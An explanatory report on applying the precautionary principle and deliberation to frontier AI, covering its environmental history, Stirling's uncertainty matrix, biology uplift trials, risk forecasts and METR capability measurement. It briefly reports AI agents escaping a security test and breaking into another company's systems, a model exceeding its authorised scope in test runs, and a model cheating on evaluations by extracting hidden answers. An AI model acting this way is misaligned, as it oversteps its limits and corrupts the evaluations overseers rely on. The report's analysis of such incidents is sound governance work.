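# Applying Precaution and Structured Deliberation to Advanced AI and Other Frontier Technologies

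## What precaution and deliberation mean, and why AI raises the question

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for making decisions about activities that may cause serious or irreversible harm when science cannot yet establish how likely that harm is. The rules vary considerably in strictness, but all hold that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against such harm. The principle emerged in environmental policy in the 1970s and has since spread to the regulation of food, chemicals, genetically modified crops and public health. It remains contested. The OECD, in *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, found no universally accepted definition, and the European Parliament's *The precautionary principle* records a split between those who see it as protecting health and the environment and those who see it as unscientific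 and an obstacle to progress.

Asbestos is a standard example of the failure that advocates of precaution want to prevent. In 1898, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the sharp, glass-like particles of asbestos dust and their harmful effects. The British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998, as the European Environment Agency recounts in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The agency says such delays happen partly because the costs of prevention are tangible, usually come soon and fall on identifiable firms, while the costs of failing to act are less tangible, less clearly distributed and slower to arrive.

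### From West Germany to Wingspread

West Germany adopted its first environmental programme on 14 October 1971, under Willy Brandt's coalition. According to the Ecologic Institute's *50 Years of Environmental Program*, the government already coupled the programme with a claim to let citizens take part. The precautionary principle, in German the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (*Vorsorge* means roughly foresight or provision), appeared in the federal government's environmental report of 1976 and in its guidelines of 1986. *Precautionary principle* (2021), by the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), contrasts it with the duty of danger prevention, which applies when people can foresee damage with reasonable probability. Precaution starts earlier, when knowledge of the damage, its likelihood or its cause is incomplete but the findings so far give reason for concern.

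In November 1987, ministers from eight European countries and a member of the European Commission brought the idea into international policy at the *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987) in London. They accepted that protecting the sea might require controls on the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". They also set a target of cutting the persistent and toxic substances reaching the water by about half between 1985 and 1995. The OSPAR convention, which now protects the North-East Atlantic, at first applied the principle only to pollution by substances and energy. OSPAR's *Precautionary Principle* describes how its commission later extended it to all human activities, so the principle applied beyond pollution well before anyone proposed it for software.

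The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it bars states from citing "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Stirling (2016) points out in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* that more states, including the sceptical United States, have accepted this version than any other.

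Six years after Rio, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) invited 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists to Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left injured people to prove what had injured them. Their consensus statement, reproduced in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), therefore placed the burden of proof (the duty to produce evidence and persuade) on the proponent of an activity. The environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder offered a still stricter version in 2002. Commentators call the Rio, Wingspread and Blackwelder versions weak, strong and super-strong, respectively.

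| | Weak | Strong | Super-strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model text | Rio Principle 15, 1992 | Wingspread statement, 1998 | Blackwelder, 2002 |
| Threat | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment | Significant damage to health or the environment, of uncertain nature or likelihood |
| Consequence | Uncertainty does not justify delay | Precautionary measures should follow | The activity may not go ahead |
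| Costs | Measures must be cost-effective | No mention | No mention |
| Burden of proof | Not stated | On the proponent | On the proponent |
| Standard of proof | Not stated | Not stated | Evidence that the damage will not occur |

The Rio text rules out one excuse for delay, the lack of full scientific certainty, but allows others, including cost. The Wingspread statement dropped the cost condition and shifted the burden of proof to the proponent of an activity. Blackwelder added a standard of proof, which sets how strong the proponent's evidence must be. He would have blocked an activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Taken literally, this standard would block every technology, because no test can prove that a harm will never happen. Even criminal courts, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt, tolerate some doubt. The complaint that precaution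 would have stopped every invention in history is a strong objection to Blackwelder's wording but a weak one to Rio's.

A single policy can also apply different grades of precaution to different activities, which matters for a technology with as many uses as AI. The North Sea ministers used mild general wording in 1987, but agreed in the same document that from 1989 nobody should dump material in the sea unless there was no practical alternative on land and the competent international organisations had been shown that the material posed no risk. That rule came close to the super-strong standard eleven years before Wingspread, though it covered only one activity, which had obvious substitutes.

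### Precaution as a process

Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, finds four features in the Rio wording that he considers essential to most versions of the principle.

Precaution applies when a technology could cause serious or irreversible harm and the science is uncertain, not merely when the technology is new. It also openly puts values such as human health or the environment ahead of commercial or institutional interests. Critics call this preference unscientific. Stirling replies that risk assessors also make value judgements when they choose a level of protection or weigh one kind of harm against another, and that it is easier to hold people to account for a stated preference than a hidden one. This answers the charge of bias, but it doesn't settle whether health should outrank, say, employment in a particular case.

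Another feature is that, once the condition holds, decision-makers owe the public more careful and explicit reasoning about what to do, which may or may not lead to tougher action. The Umweltbundesamt likewise describes responses ranging from gathering information to a ban. The last feature is that precaution applies to every option, including "doing nothing". On this view, a government misapplies the principle if it examines a new energy source for unknown harms but not the old one. All options get the same scrutiny, but the preference for health and the environment remains. Of Stirling's four features, this one has the least support in the text of Principle 15, which concerns only the postponement of measures. The Wingspread participants explicitly required examining "the full range of alternatives, including no action".

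The precautionary principle does not tell an official whether to approve a given product. Opponents have long treated this as a defect, asking what counts as "serious" and when science has ever offered full certainty. Stirling concedes that these questions would be damaging if the principle were a complete decision rule that gave an answer from the facts alone, but he denies that it is one. As general principles, proportionality and cost-effectiveness are equally indefinite, and officials make them workable through particular methods and procedures. He regards precaution as more important as "an epistemic and deliberative process" that prompts people to look for a wider range of knowledge, examine alternatives and hedge against what nobody has foreseen. This report calls the resulting assessment precautionary appraisal. It covers unknowns, alternatives, claimed benefits and values, and officials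 use it where ordinary risk assessment is not enough.

Stirling rejects the European Commission's position that precaution belongs only to the management of risk, after scientists have finished assessing it, because uncertainty, if it is real, affects the assessment as well. His answer to the charge that precaution is vague is persuasive, but it has drawbacks, some of which he admits. A fuller appraisal takes money, attention and time up front. The outcome also depends heavily on who runs the process and decides when it has gone on long enough, because two competent bodies could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

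### Why deliberation belongs with it

Deliberation is structured reasoning among experts, affected people or citizens, in which participants state claims and values, challenge them and keep a record of the exchange. An opinion poll does not qualify, because respondents do not have to give reasons. A consultation also does not qualify if the agency collects letters and answers none of them.

The link between deliberation and precaution comes partly from the founding texts. The Wingspread participants wanted decisions about precaution to be "open, informed and democratic", with a place for anyone the activity might harm. Howard's *Eight Tenets of Precaution* counts this as one of the statement's three explicit tenets, alongside the burden of proof. The Rio Declaration makes a looser connection. Its Principle 10 provides for public participation, with rights to information and to a part in decisions,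 but the drafters did not tie it to Principle 15, which covers precaution. The RECIPES guidance on precaution in the EU, which the Ecologic Institute publishes, includes a chapter on participatory approaches.

The better argument for linking precaution with deliberation is that expertise has limits under uncertainty. When the evidence cannot settle a regulatory question, Stirling would rather settle it by open argument about which values to put first than by an assumption buried in a model. Outsiders may also know things that specialists do not. Stirling's examples include birdwatchers who understood the dynamics of fish stocks and communities around the Great Lakes with direct experience of pollution. And established interests are the most likely to impose their own description of a problem on a regulator. He cites the handling of BSE, the cattle disease that struck Britain in the 1980s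 and 1990s, as a case where officials failed to let citizens check the assumptions.

However, deliberation cannot supply missing toxicological data, and a badly chosen panel may reproduce the imbalance it was meant to correct. The argument shows that value judgements need open scrutiny, but not that any particular forum provides it.

### Why AI raises the question

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes a problem familiar to environmental regulators. Experts disagree by orders of magnitude about how soon powerful AI systems will arrive, new abilities can emerge abruptly, and it is hard to predict how systems will fail. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that fall beyond a two-year horizon or below a set likelihood, so official planning can leave out a grave danger because nobody knows when it will arise. *Governing frontier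 general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) warns that public institutions cannot base their governance on a single forecast of AI progress through 2030.

In this report, a developer is the company or laboratory that trains an AI model and decides whether to release it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in software. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards, and evaluations provide the evidence that a model has reached it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* likens evaluation regimes to tripwires because they can signal that an ability has arrived but cannot forecast when the next one will.

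In *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, the comparative lawyer Claudia Amodio (2025) sharply contrasts how ecological and digital governance treat gaps in knowledge. Ecological governance treats uncertainty as a reason to act and a permanent feature of complex systems, whereas those who govern AI tend to treat it as a temporary problem that more data, better engineering or better prediction will solve. Her main example is the EU's AI Act. Its drafters recognised that AI is dynamic and unpredictable, yet they based oversight on risk categories, conformity assessments and industry-led standards, all of which assume that someone can know and control the risks in advance. She finds the same divide over participation, with ecological policy more open to lay people and different kinds of knowledge, and digital policy largely controlled by specialists and powerful companies.

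This comparison is convincing as an account of official doctrine, since environmental policy has a doctrine of precaution and AI policy lacks one. But it makes environmental policy look more precautionary than it often is in practice. Amodio grants that political and economic constraints often limit precaution there, and Stirling's central complaint is that environmental and health regulators keep falling back on narrow risk assessment.

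Whether that doctrine would suit AI depends on how closely AI resembles the chemicals and crops for which governments developed it. A regulator who licenses a pesticide knows the crop and the dose, but a frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. A list of intended uses therefore can't cover every possible harm, and regulators may have to appraise a particular ability or use. AI also changes quickly and, as *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* stresses, unevenly. Asbestos stayed the same during the hundred years in which evidence about it accumulated, whereas developers may release a model's successor before anyone completes a long study of the original. This rapid change strengthens the case for acting early, but it weakens any measure that depends on findings about one model.

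Competition between states complicates precaution. The North Sea ministers faced a milder form of this problem because their countries shared a sea and could agree on a common cut. Amodio describes AI as celebrated for the economic growth and geopolitical influence it may bring. A government that expects its rivals to continue will doubt that its own restraint reduces the danger. The claimed benefits are also large. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) names medicine and science, while describing the full consequences of AI breakthroughs as fundamentally uncertain. If the benefits are that large, holding back a technology that would have been safe would be a serious loss. But the claims often come from people with a commercial interest. Stirling would examine claimed benefits as closely as alleged harms, and he cites the drug DES, given to pregnant women, as a case where regulators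 did not.

The developer of a frontier model holds much of the evidence about it. Chemical manufacturers hold test data too, and the histories of tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol that Stirling lists show how self-serving interpretations of uncertainty can be. But an independent laboratory can buy a chemical and test it. Unless a developer publishes the model itself, outsiders can test it only through the access the developer grants.

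These are differences of degree, but AI differs in kind once developers connect a model to tools and let it carry out tasks. The system can then act, for example by running programs and sending messages, and a fault may be a series of steps that nobody ordered. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Chemicals spread and crops cross-pollinate, but neither responds to being examined, and the methods of environmental appraisal depend on that.

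The procedure that follows from this literature begins by establishing what researchers know and do not know about a technology, including the possibility of outcomes nobody has thought of. Decision-makers then decide whether precaution applies, set the burden and standard of proof, and compare the options, including doing nothing. Deliberation on a defined question and set of options follows, although Stirling would involve stakeholders as early as the initial screening. Finally, decision-makers choose measures and set the conditions for tightening or lifting them. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, in September 2026 is a real decision on which to try the whole procedure.

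## Establishing what is known and what is not

Precautionary appraisal begins by establishing how much is known. Conventional risk assessment multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability, so it needs sound knowledge of both. Stirling uses these two requirements as the axes of a matrix, with one axis for knowledge of the possible outcomes and the other for knowledge of their probabilities.

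| | Outcomes well characterised | Outcomes disputed or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods well founded | Risk: probabilistic assessment | Ambiguity: multi-criteria and participatory methods |
| Likelihoods not well founded | Uncertainty: scenarios, intervals, sensitivity tests | Ignorance: monitoring, diversity, reversibility |

### The four states and their methods

A motor insurer faces risk in the strict sense, because it knows what kinds of accidents happen and can estimate how likely they are from millions of past ones. Stirling does not object to probabilistic assessment in such cases.

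Under uncertainty the outcomes are known, but there is no sound basis for a single set of probabilities. The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew this distinction about a century ago. An analyst can still describe scenarios, put an interval around each estimate and run a sensitivity test, changing one assumption at a time to see whether the preferred option changes. If the same option stays best across the whole plausible range, the choice doesn't depend on the missing probability. If the preferred option changes when some probability passes, say, 3 per cent, the analyst at least knows that it is worth investigating whether the probability is above that level.

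Ambiguity is disagreement about which outcomes matter, how to describe them or how to weigh them, and it may persist after the events have happened. Multi-criteria methods score each option separately on criteria such as health, cost and employment, then show how the ranking changes with the weights. Participatory methods bring in people who would choose other criteria or weights.

Stirling supports this part of the matrix with a result from rational choice theory. Suppose three equal groups are deciding whether to ban, license or freely permit political advertising written by AI. The first group prefers a ban to licensing and licensing to free permission. The second ranks licensing first, then permission, then a ban, and the third ranks permission first, then a ban, then licensing. Two groups out of three prefer a ban to licensing, two prefer licensing to permission, and two prefer permission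 to a ban, so the majority's ranking is circular. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule for three or more options can avoid all such problems while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. Stirling concludes that a single "sound scientific" answer is a contradiction in terms in a plural society. That goes further than the theorem, since parliaments in plural societies still pass laws. But Arrow's result does undermine the practice of presenting one set of weights as neutral.

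Under ignorance, nobody can fully list either the outcomes or their probabilities. Stirling's examples are the hole in the ozone layer, BSE and chemicals that disrupt hormones. In each case, assessors did not know the mechanism existed, so they had no probability to calculate. AI has already produced surprises of this sort, including a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Monitoring, diversity and reversibility suit ignorance because they do not require a list of harms. Monitoring may catch a surprise early, diversity prevents one failure from reaching everything at once, and reversibility allows people to withdraw a technology that goes wrong.

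Stirling says the four states typically occur together and calls his scheme a heuristic rather than a taxonomy. This matters because the labels are easy to abuse. A company can insist that its product presents only "risk" and offer a reassuring percentage, while a campaigner can claim "ignorance" about almost anything. Assessors can guard against both by deciding separately which states apply to each harm, and often to each part of a harm.

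### Four AI harms

| Harm | Outcomes | Likelihoods | Leading state | Methods that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of a narrow classifier | Missed cases and false alarms | Measured on cases like those it will meet | Risk | Probabilistic assessment, with checks for changed conditions |
| Help to novices in biology | Accidents or attacks with a pathogen | Some evidence on laboratory skill, little on who would try | Uncertainty | Intervals, scenarios, sensitivity tests, repeated trials |
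| Effects on jobs or public debate | Disputed: which changes are harms, and to whom | Measurable for some effects | Ambiguity | Multi-criteria and participatory methods |
| Loss of control of capable agents | Some scenarios described, others perhaps not yet imagined | Frequencies in artificial tests only | Ignorance, with uncertainty about the described scenarios | Monitoring, diversity, reversibility |

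A narrow classifier is a program that sorts cases into a few categories, such as scans with and without a suspected tumour. If it makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 labelled scans, its measured error rate is 2 per cent, and standard statistical methods give a range of about 1.7 to 2.3 per cent for the true rate. This range holds only while new scans resemble the labelled ones. If the hospital buys a different scanner, the 2 per cent becomes a guess. Someone must also decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed tumour, so even the safest row of the table contains some ambiguity.

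The proportions are reversed for jobs and public debate. Economists can measure whether firms hire fewer young programmers, but they cannot determine from a larger sample whether cheaper software makes up for it.

Loss of control means that an AI agent (a model acting through tools) does things its operators did not authorise and cannot readily stop. Developers publish some measurements of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permitted scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. If a model never fails in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence, so 300 trials without a failure would not rule out a rate of 1 per cent.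 This calculation applies only to situations like those in the test. OpenAI designed the test in light of the July incident, so it covers a kind of failure that had already occurred.

### What a good trial can settle: novices in the laboratory

Biology has the best evidence of the three harder rows. The fear is that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will give untrained people the skills to make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this, the largest of its kind made public. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other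 76 could use only the internet. Nobody received protocols or technical help.

The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed it, compared with five without them (6.6 per cent).

Nine successes are too few to tell whether the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them, and a panel of subject experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The novices found the work far harder than either group expected. Given the success rate in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures tended to favour the models. People who had them were ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 69 per cent of them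 succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without them.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies in this range, which runs from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. They estimated the probability of any benefit at 85.5 per cent.

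So the interval does not show that language models give novices no help. It does make a fivefold or tenfold gain look very unlikely for these people, tasks and models. But if the interval leaves equal tails, there is still about one chance in forty that the true figure exceeds 2.62, and a regulator worried about a pandemic may not want to treat that chance as zero. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

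The trial's other limit is its age, as its newest models arrived in August 2025. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. Bad advice from the models was part of the reason many participants failed one task. The original analysis had counted 56 participants as requesting the right DNA fragments for it, of whom only 12 finished, which pointed to a lack of manual skill. But the notebooks showed that many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect that later trials could find more uplift. This is a reasonable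 inference, but a new trial is still needed to test it.

Results on computer-based tasks looked very different, even in 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87), though the groups were small, with 57 people in all. The two studies' intervals do not overlap, but their results do not contradict each other, since one study measured answers and the other measured living cells and virus. Choosing the better proxy for danger is a matter of judgement, which adds some ambiguity to a row that the table classes as uncertainty.

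Nor would a perfect trial yield the probability of an attack. Roughly, the expected number of successful attacks in a year is

*A* × *p* × *R*,

where *A* is the number of serious attempts, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI, and *R* the multiplier from using it. The trial bears on *R*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that analysts can place *A* × *p* only somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. With *R* between 0.74 and 2.62, the product then ranges over a factor of about 350. *R* contributes a factor of 3.5 to that spread, and the rest comes from not knowing who might try and how well they would do. AI may also raise *A* by tempting people who would otherwise not have started, which no trial with paid volunteers can show.

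### Forecasts of catastrophe

No one can run a trial for the loss-of-control row, so the public argument relies on judgement. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects this and similar statements. It describes the premises as hotly contested and reports that most people in the same circle expect such dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

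*Forecasting Existential Risks* describes a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, for subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.1 per cent. The organisers paid participants for persuading others as well as for accuracy, yet months of argument barely brought the two groups' forecasts closer.

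*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a smaller project the Institute published in 2024, examined why people disagree. It paired people worried about AI, whose median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, with sceptics at 0.12 per cent, and asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. On average, the answer to one of the best questions would close only about a twentieth of the gap. When the participants considered a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, the estimates were much closer, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried group. Much of the disagreement was about how soon harm might come and what counts as a catastrophe, and less of it was about whether AI is dangerous at all.

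Track records have not settled it either. In 2025 the Institute scored the tournament's short-range questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts had put it at 8.6 per cent. An AI did so in July 2025. This weakens the case for deferring to the superforecasters, but it doesn't vindicate the experts' estimate of extinction, because forecasting AI's mathematical ability takes a different skill from forecasting whether it will kill people. The Institute found no link between accuracy on the short-range questions and views on the long-range danger.

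The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They reasoned that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, as insurers do, or by deriving it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Extinction from AI has no comparable past events and no such theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether they are good at judging this. There is only one case to observe, and distinguishing an estimate of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent would take about 300 comparable cases without an extinction. If the 1 per cent estimate were right, a run that long would occur only about 5 per cent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a liberal state should not restrict people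 on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

Their case against using the tournament's medians in a cost-benefit calculation is very strong. It is weaker against precaution, which is meant for situations where the probability cannot be established. A government that ignores a danger because the estimates are unreliable is in effect estimating the probability at zero, which is no better supported than 3 per cent. The argument about liberty favours inaction less clearly than it seems to, because reasonable people can also reject the belief that a powerful system is safe.

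### Building the number from its parts

Another response is to model the harm step by step, as engineers do for nuclear plants, instead of asking for a single overall probability. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine such risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. Each splits an attack into stages. Experts then estimate how an AI model with a given score on hacking benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. A computer draws random values from these estimates many thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows the combined uncertainty. SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts. This costs little, but their estimates are hard to count as independent evidence.

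Models like these suit cybercrime fairly well because attacks are frequent and investigators keep records. Even where the total is unreliable, the structure shows which step matters most and which defence would do the most good. The models suit loss of control much less well, because the analyst must list the steps in advance, and under ignorance the step that matters may be missing from the list.

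The link between benchmark scores and real danger is also weak. Gregory Lewis, in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the y being the vertical axis of a progress chart), argues that scores can rank models but cannot measure how far apart they are. A small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If he is right, an expert who predicts a rise in attacks from a rise in benchmark scores is relying mostly on their own judgment.

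### When the measuring instrument reaches its ceiling

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time that people typically take over tasks which the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same set and fits a curve:

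P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. To estimate *h*, METR needs many tasks shorter and longer than *h*. Once a model solves nearly every task in the set, there are too few failures to determine *h*.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early March METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval already covered her entire range for December. She adds that METR's task set contains few very long tasks, and that the human completion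 times for those are often guesses.

Cheating by models has made measurement even harder. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR found that the resulting time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored the runs that involved cheating.

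Even below the ceiling, the scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extending a straight line of doublings into the future assumes that each doubling is about equally hard, which is not true over part of the range.

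Success rates on real work are lower still. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing certain software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used the company's data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while projections from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. He is right that benchmarks select for tidy tasks, but his multiples deserve the same suspicion as METR's. If Fithian's flat stretch also exists in office work, part of the gap represents little difference in ability. The 80 per cent threshold is also an employer's standard,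 and an attacker who can retry freely may be content with 10 per cent.

METR has responded by changing how it measures capabilities. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found nothing useful among the evaluations that AI models designed for them, while progress on tasks that a computer can check remained exponential. Kapoor welcomed the change. However, longer and more open tasks take more effort to build and score. Monitoring is the main defence against ignorance, and it stops working if models become too capable for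 each set of tasks before the next one is ready.

Developers know some things that the public doesn't. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much the company's own models were speeding up its research. They estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives their range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot judge the estimate. An appraisal should record such gaps separately, because disclosure could fill them immediately. A new trial might fill the gap in biology within a year, but neither disclosure nor trials would produce a complete list of the ways in which agents might escape control.

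### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian statistician may think the whole matrix is misconceived. On this view, a probability is a degree of belief, and people always have one because they have to act. A minister who releases a model shows roughly how likely she thinks a disaster is, given what she believes is at stake. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that someone whose betting odds break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Uncertainty in Stirling's sense would then be risk with an unstated probability. Stirling quotes de Finetti for the view that probabilities "do not exist" under such conditions, but the quotation doesn't support him. De Finetti meant that probabilities never exist outside people's heads, and he still applied them to every kind of uncertainty.

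Theorists of imprecise probability object that the betting argument assumes a person will take either side of a bet at the same price. Someone might pay up to 1 penny for a ticket worth £1 if a disaster occurs, refuse to sell the same ticket for less than 20 pence, and decline to trade in between. These prices express a belief that ranges from 1 to 20 per cent, yet no opponent can combine bets at them so that the person is certain to lose money.

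A thought experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961 shows why probability ranges are tempting. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that they think black has a probability below one third. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies that they think black has a probability above one third. No single probability fits both choices, but a range does if people judge each bet by the lowest chance of winning they consider possible.

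Bayesians can answer that Ellsberg's subjects were making a mistake, and that Bayesian theory already separates solid beliefs from flimsy ones. If two people both give a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, one's belief may rest on the equivalent of 100 earlier tosses and the other's on the equivalent of two. After ten heads in a row, the first moves to about 55 per cent and the second to about 92. The probability distribution behind each person's initial estimate shows how much they have to learn. This is a good answer, and it may be sufficient for one careful person. The endpoints of an imprecise range are also hard to justify, since someone has to explain why one is 20 per cent and not 25.

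Unlike a single careful person, though, a ministry must assemble its degree of belief from advisers who disagree. If it takes the 0.12 and 20 per cent of the Institute's two groups, the ordinary average is about 10 per cent and the geometric mean about 1.5 per cent. Both formulas are respectable, but the choice between them changes the answer more than sixfold, and hardly anyone who reads the final figure will know that somebody made that choice. The distribution that the Bayesian was relying on tends to be lost before the advice reaches the minister. Stirling explains that officials want simple justifications that win acceptance and help to manage blame, and a single figure serves these purposes whether or not the science supports it.

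Refusing to give numbers also has drawbacks. Christiano's "reasonable chance" could mean 5 per cent or 50, so no one will be able to score its accuracy. An agency should collect probabilities from named people, publish the full range with the reasons, and ask each person which finding would change their estimate. If the estimates range from 0.1 to 20 per cent, the agency should not average them.

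## Deciding whether precaution applies

No agency can carry out a precautionary appraisal of every product, so someone has to sort the threats first. In *Precautionary Risk Regulation in European Governance*, Klinke, Dreyer and colleagues (2006) proposed a three-stage procedure of screening, appraisal and management. The team, which included Stirling and the German sociologist Ortwin Renn, had developed it in a project funded by the European Commission from 2001 to 2003.

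### The screening procedure

*The Precautionary Principle* (Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold, 2004), an earlier account of the model, lists the questions in order. If the answer to a question is yes, the threat, or the part of it in question, goes to the appraisal named in the same row.

| Question | Typical criteria | Appraisal | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the threat definitely serious? | Causes cancer or genetic damage; persists, spreads or accumulates | Presumption of prevention | Affected parties, if anyone argues for an exception |
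| Is it scientifically uncertain? | New kind of product or process; weak theory; models or data that do not fit | Precautionary appraisal | Outside experts and stakeholder groups |
| Is it complex or large in scale? | Causes that add up; many people exposed; long delays | Extended risk assessment | Independent specialists from several disciplines |
| Is it ambiguous? | Fear of catastrophe; political conflict; unfair distribution of harm | Deliberation | Stakeholders and affected citizens |
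| None of these | | Standard risk assessment | The agency's own staff |

In this scheme, a threat can be certain even if nobody knows whom it will harm. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* gives the example of smoking. Doctors cannot tell which smoker will develop lung cancer, but the link is firmly established across the population. Discouraging smoking is therefore prevention, whereas limiting the electromagnetic fields of mobile phones would be precaution.

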